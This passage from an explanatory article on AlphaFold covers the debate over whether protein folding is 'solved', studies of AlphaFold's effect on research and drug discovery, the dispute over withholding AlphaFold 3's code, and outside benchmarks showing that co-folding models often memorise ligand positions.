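The dispute over this phrase is partly about what the problem was. One question is what shape a given chain ends up in. Another is how it gets there. In 1969, the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain cannot simply try every shape. As Hill and Stein (2026) recount in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. If it tried 10¹³ a second, it would need

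10⁴⁷ ÷ 10¹³ = 10³⁴ seconds

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the chain folds into it, often in under a second, or which forces guide it. The model refines its prediction in steps, but nobody has shown that these steps match the ones a real protein goes through as it folds.

When the 2020 CASP results came out, the contest's founder, John Moult, said the problem was solved "in some sense", and others said so without that qualification. Four structural biologists, Peter Moore, Wayne Hendrickson, Richard Henderson and Axel Brunger, objected in a 2022 letter to *Science* titled "The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved". Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) called the new methods transformative in their editorial *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, but argued that biology still needs experimental structures.

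On its website, Google DeepMind uses "solved" more narrowly, to refer to the problem that determining one structure can take years of work. That claim is often close to true for a protein with one stable shape and a high confidence score, but it is too strong for the fine details of a pocket or for a protein that switches folds. The fold-switching tests suggest that AlphaFold has not fully learned the energies involved in how proteins fold, and a model could predict final shapes very well without learning them.

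### Effects on research

The most widely cited study of AlphaFold's impact comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) report in *AI in Science* that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45–49% higher than a baseline of ordinary structural biology research. The study also found that AlphaFold had a larger effect on structures than three groups of other recent advances: AI methods for predicting proteins, prediction methods without AI, and other new techniques in structural biology.

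The results for medicine and industry were mixed. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as baseline papers to be cited in a clinical article, but researchers and laboratories that used AlphaFold saw no significant increase in such citations. Papers linked to AlphaFold and researchers who used it were 23–34% more likely to be cited in patents, about the same increase as for the other advances.

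Google DeepMind cites this as an independent analysis. The Innovation Growth Lab also describes it as independent, but says it was a commissioned study with support from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also says that more than 200,000 papers have used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson give a similar figure, 218,000, but most of those papers are linked to AlphaFold only indirectly, because they cite other papers linked to it. Nearly 41,000 cite AlphaFold's main papers directly, and about 68% of those, or 28,000, do so for their methods.

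The 45–49% figure is hard to interpret mainly because researchers choose whether to use AlphaFold. A large, well-funded laboratory with good microscopes may adopt new software sooner, and would have produced more structures anyway. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Yu which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Cause can also run the other way, because someone already solving a structure has more reason to use and cite a prediction. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, but could not match them on unobserved factors such as resources or plans, and they say that their study cannot establish cause.

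Hill and Stein, economists at Northwestern University and the University of California, Berkeley, looked at the whole field instead, in a paper that names no funder. They found that the rate at which scientists deposit experimental structures hardly changed after AlphaFold's release. This does not necessarily contradict the other study. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 were associated with papers citing AlphaFold 2. If those teams produced 47% more because of AlphaFold, then for every 100 structures deposited, they would have produced about 14 without it (20.5 ÷ 1.47) instead of 20.5. AlphaFold would then have raised the total by only about 7%, which would be hard to see in counts that vary from quarter to quarter.

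AlphaFold has changed how crystallographers work. X-ray detectors record the strength of the scattered rays but not their phase, the relative timing of the waves, which is needed to calculate the electron density map. Crystallographers usually get around this by starting from the structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, they used this method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a known relative than for proteins with one. Hill and Stein found that by early 2024 the gap was below 10 points, and that more than half of the starting models reported for proteins without a known relative came from AlphaFold.

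To measure the effect on other biology, Hill and Stein compared proteins instead of researchers, which avoids the problem of who chooses to use AlphaFold. About 8% of the 546,646 proteins in their sample already had an experimental structure in July 2021, so a prediction added little. For the rest, it was new information. Because solved proteins had many times more papers to begin with, the economists compared rates of growth:

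(papers on unsolved proteins, after ÷ before) ÷ (papers on solved proteins, after ÷ before)

If the release had no effect, this ratio should be about 1. It was 1.16 to 1.25 over the whole period after the release, and 1.35 to 1.40 by 2024. The count leaves out papers that report structures. Sun and colleagues found a similar shift among experimental structures. The share from unfamiliar protein families had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release.

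The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A ratio of 1.35 would mean that about a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins would not otherwise have been written, yet only about 2% of all protein papers that year cited AlphaFold. Hill and Stein suggest that many biologists may use the database without citing it, but something else may also have drawn attention to these proteins.

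One of the papers in their data shows how a prediction can lead to a discovery. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein with no experimental structure and no known role in reproduction. The prediction led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that binds Bouncer. Further experiments supported the idea, and the team published the findings in *Cell* in 2024.

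### Whether structure holds back new drugs

Much of the excitement about AlphaFold concerned medicine. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a blog for *Science*, argued in 2022 that a missing protein structure seldom holds up a drug. Most candidates fail later, in human trials, because the chosen protein turns out not to control the disease or because the drug has harmful effects, and a better structure does little to prevent either problem.

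Structures do help at some stages of drug development, such as designing a molecule once the target protein is known. Biologists had already shown that HIV needs an enzyme called protease to multiply when crystallographers solved the enzyme's structure in 1989. Chemists used the structure to design molecules that block the enzyme, and the first such drug, saquinavir, won approval in 1995.

Hill and Stein examined an early stage of drug discovery by counting published measurements of how small molecules act on proteins. They found no significant shift through 2024 towards proteins that had lacked a structure before AlphaFold, though the estimate is imprecise and drug companies keep much of this work private. They doubt the explanation is that the best targets already had structures, since as many as 4,500 human proteins may be suitable targets and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them.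 They think it more likely that biologists know too little about the function of the proteins whose structures were newly predicted. That may be changing, since research on how these proteins relate to disease had grown markedly by 2024.

As of 2026, the published evidence supports Lowe's view of the first steps of drug discovery. It is too early to judge finished drugs, because developing one usually takes 10 to 15 years. A project that began with the first public predictions in 2021 would normally reach patients between 2031 and 2036.

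## The AlphaFold 3 code dispute and the tests by outsiders

### Publication without code

Google DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to make predictions, so researchers could run it on altered inputs and even retrain it. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024, the company released neither the code nor the weights. It offered a free web server for non-commercial use and pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms but cannot be run.

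The server accepted 10 jobs a day, later 20, and users had to pick ligands from a fixed list of biological molecules, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. They could not enter a new drug-like molecule, which ruled out the most useful test of a drug discovery tool: checking whether it can predict a new molecule's recently measured position in a protein. Common biological molecules were a poor substitute because they appear in many of the structures AlphaFold 3 trained on. The daily limit also ruled out large tests. One benchmark that outsiders later used has 2,600 structures, which would have taken 260 days at 10 a day.

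Ten scientists wrote an open letter to *Nature*'s editors within a week, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by the end of May. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that Google DeepMind had gained the standing of a peer-reviewed article without letting anyone reproduce the results. They thought the amount of disclosure suited "an announcement on a company website". They accused *Nature* of unequally applying its written policies on giving code to reviewers and readers. They also argued that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that with so little access to the original, nobody could be sure the copy matched it.

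One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He asked for the code repeatedly but never got it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. GEN reports that they did not show him the revised paper before publishing it.

*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She said the journal tries to make code available on reasonable request but accepts exceptions, and that its editors consider "the potential implications for biosecurity", among other factors. When they make an exception, they ask authors for an alternative such as pseudocode, which the reviewers see. An editorial on 22 May argued that journals should work with companies to get their research published, because companies and other private funders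 pay for most of the world's research and much of it never reaches a peer-reviewed journal. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, replied that *Nature* was applying a double standard, since it expects academics to provide their code.

Google DeepMind gave a commercial reason for holding back the code. It had developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company in London that was already using the model to design drugs. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, said the company had to balance scientists' access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". In *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024), Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who had signed the letter, pointed out that the company had never cited biosecurity as a reason. He also noted that when Google DeepMind did have safety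 concerns about AlphaMissense, its model of disease-causing mutations, it published the code and withheld only parts of the model. John Jumper's account is also hard to reconcile with Skipper's. He told reporters that the company had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that AlphaFold 3's benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risk.

### The release and its terms

After more than 500 people signed the letter, Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The release came on 11 November 2024, as Goddard (2024) noted in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*.

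Anyone may download and adapt the code under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires adapted versions to carry the same licence. The weights have tighter terms. Google's *AlphaFold 3* request form restricts them to non-commercial organisations, such as universities, non-profit institutes, news organisations and government bodies, and promises an answer in two or three business days. Google DeepMind also forbids the use of weights not received directly from Google. The ban on commercial use extends to the model's predictions. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), a note attached to the original paper, describes the release as inference code, which makes predictions but does not train a model. University chemists could now test AlphaFold 3 on any molecule, though drug companies still could not use it.

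Other groups had started building their own versions. AlQuraishi's group worked from the pseudocode, and its model, OpenFold3, came out in October 2025, about 17 months after the paper. The pseudocode did help others rebuild the model, but slowly, which supports both sides of the dispute. Other teams released Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix, which have much the same design as AlphaFold 3. Researchers call all of these co-folding models, because they predict the shape of the protein and the position of the ligand together.

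### Ligands unlike those in training

AlphaFold 3 had beaten the docking program Vina on a benchmark called PoseBusters. On the benchmark's second version, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands correctly, and more than 93% when given the location of the binding site. Vina, given the same information, placed about 60% correctly. Abramson and colleagues had used a date cutoff to keep the test structures out of the training data, but the model may still have trained on very similar ones, because drug researchers often make dozens of slightly different molecules for one protein and determine a structure with each.

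Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, measured how much this matters. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 high-quality protein–ligand structures released after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. For each one, the team searched the training data for the most similar structure and gave it a score from 0 to 100. The score multiplies the percentage of the binding pocket that the two structures share by the overlap between their ligands, from 0 to 1. If a training structure shares 90% of the pocket but its ligand sits differently, with an overlap of 0.4, the score is

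90 × 0.4 = 36

To count as correct, a prediction had to meet the usual 2-ångström limit and also reproduce most of the ligand's contacts with the protein.

Accuracy fell for all four models as the structures became less similar to the training data, though AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than the others. The technology blogger Dubach reports that it was right about 23% of the time on the least familiar structures, those scoring 20 or below. Škrinjar and colleagues calculated that 87% of the PoseBusters structures score above 50. The original result therefore mostly measures how well AlphaFold 3 performs on proteins and ligands similar to those in its training data.

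To test whether the unfamiliar structures were harder, the team ran a docking program on both familiar and unfamiliar structures, supplying the true shape of each protein. The program did about equally well on both, which suggests that the unfamiliar ones are no harder physically. The models' errors were mostly in how they positioned the ligand, since they usually found the right pocket and predicted its shape well.

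Škrinjar and colleagues concluded that the models largely memorise ligand positions. To test how accurate copying alone could be, they took the ligand's position from the most similar training structure and fitted the new ligand to it. On familiar structures, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy when they scored only the ligand's position. The comparison overstates how well copying works, because they used the correct answer to choose the best structure to copy.

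More training data has not helped much so far. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1 but was no better on unfamiliar structures. The models did better on unfamiliar structures when the ligand was a common biological molecule or close to one, probably because the PDB contains such molecules in many different pockets. The original AlphaFold server allowed these kinds of ligand, so tests on it would probably have made the model look better at placing drugs than it is.

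*Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, which describes a separate benchmark called *PoseBench*, also found that co-folding models struggle when a ligand binds in a new way. The models still generally beat conventional docking programs, and AlphaFold 3 did best overall. As Škrinjar and colleagues point out, an experienced chemist can get more out of docking by preparing each protein by hand, but that takes time and skill.

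### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed proteins so that their ligands should no longer fit, to test what AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and the older RoseTTAFold All-Atom had learned. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. AlphaFold 3 placed ATP almost perfectly in the normal protein, with an error of 0.2 ångströms.

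They then replaced the amino acids that touch ATP in three ways:

- With glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold ATP in place.
- With phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket.
- With amino acids that differ from the originals in shape and chemical properties.

With glycine, all four models still put ATP in the pocket in much the same position. This is the weakest of the three tests, because a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere and an emptied pocket still has room. The phenylalanine test is stronger because the bulky side chains take up that room. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved ATP but kept it close to the old site, while the other two models left it entirely inside the pocket. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

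CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a structure that wasn't, the enzyme MEK1 with a drug-like inhibitor. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 still placed the inhibitor in almost the same position after all three changes. The team then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand structures. Of the ligands it had placed correctly in the normal proteins, more than half stayed in the same position after each type of change. Even among predictions with a confidence above 80, the model put 78% of ligands in the right place in the normal proteins and still put 42–52% there after the changes.

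The results suggest that the models identify a protein from the rest of its sequence and place the ligand where similar proteins bind theirs. Chemistry still seems to have some effect on their predictions. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds, Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket after the first addition and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually. The altered proteins are also extreme cases, since a drug researcher would rarely replace a whole binding site. But researchers do need to know whether a single mutation will stop a drug from working, and a model that fails to predict the effect of eleven mutations at once is unlikely to be reliable on one.

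### Knowing which predictions to trust

A model that is often wrong can still be useful if its users can tell when it is wrong. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) used predictions from seven co-folding models on Runs N' Poses to test how much it helps to keep the most confident of 25 structures. Choosing by the models' confidence in how the ligand and protein fit together gave a correct structure 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random. In about three quarters of cases, the 25 structures were all right or all wrong, so the choice made no difference. In the rest, choosing by confidence was only slightly better than choosing at random.

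Whether the 25 structures agree with one another turned out to be a better guide. Broster and colleagues measure the distance from the ligand in each structure to its position in the three most similar structures, count anything over 2 ångströms as 2, and calculate

score = 1 − (average distance ÷ 2)

The score is 0.9 if the distances average 0.2 ångströms, and 0 if no two structures agree to within 2 ångströms. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction, it ranks the correct one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 76% for the models' own confidence. It needs no further training, so anyone who can run a model many times can use it. Agreement still doesn't prove that a prediction is correct, because a model can make the same mistake 25 times.

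A large test on a single protein gave more encouraging results. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on 557 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, using crystal structures determined after the models' training cut-offs. Each model placed more than half of the ligands correctly and did better than a docking program. AlphaFold 3 correctly placed some ligands that were quite unlike any molecule in its training data. Every ligand bound to the same site, so the test provides evidence about new molecules in one pocket but little about new pockets.

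Finding a drug also requires knowing which molecules bind at all. The same researchers compared prediction methods on hundreds of molecules that docking had picked out for three other proteins and chemists had then tested in the laboratory. According to the abstract on PREreview, a site for reviewing preprints, AlphaFold 3's confidence was worse at separating molecules that bind from those that don't than either docking scores or Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength.

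### Isomorphic Labs' closed system and the open models

Isomorphic Labs has accepted the main finding of these tests. When it announced a successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), in February 2026, the company wrote that benchmarks had shown AlphaFold 3 to be less accurate on structures unlike its training data (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar structures in Runs N' Poses. According to Dubach, IsoDDE gets 50% of those structures right. The company also reported that IsoDDE predicts a molecule's binding strength more accurately than slow physics-based calculations do.

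Outsiders cannot check these results. Isomorphic Labs released a 27-page technical report but no code, weights or public server, and Jaderberg, now its president, said the company had no plans to reveal the method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called the system "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added that "we know nothing of the details". He was most impressed by its results on unfamiliar molecules, which suggested to him that the company had done something new. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic Labs had been seeking access to drug companies' private structures, so nobody outside could tell how much of the gain came from extra data. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his team was still making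 gains with public data.

Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE on its own website and did not present it as a peer-reviewed paper. According to the 2024 letter, that is what a company should do with results it will not let others reproduce. But access to IsoDDE is narrower than access to AlphaFold 3 was even on its first day, when scientists at least had pseudocode and a server. In *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, Alex Morehead, one of *PoseBench*'s developers, worried that other companies would follow and that the field would lose its habit of checking results independently. Morehead also wanted to see laboratory tests.

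By early 2026, several open models had come close to matching AlphaFold 3, and scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had released Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly molecules bind. Drug companies are not allowed to use AlphaFold 3, but they can build on open models. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five of them jointly trained OpenFold3 on their private data without revealing it to one another. This could ease the shortage of training examples that Škrinjar and colleagues blame for some of the memorisation, though the benefit may be limited to those companies.

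In July 2026 Aureka AI Research released OpenDDE, with its training code and weights, under a licence that allows commercial use. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) describes it as the first model with such a licence to match IsoDDE's accuracy. The main comparisons concern antibodies, immune-system proteins that drug companies also use as medicines. On 164 recent structures of antibodies bound to their targets, OpenDDE predicted 66.4% of the contact surfaces acceptably, against 50.0% for Protenix and 21.9% for OpenFold3. Its developers used 400 graphics processors for most of the training, more than many university groups can afford. Their own chart of antibody results still shows a gap between OpenDDE and IsoDDE, and they took IsoDDE's score from Isomorphic Labs because they could not run the system.
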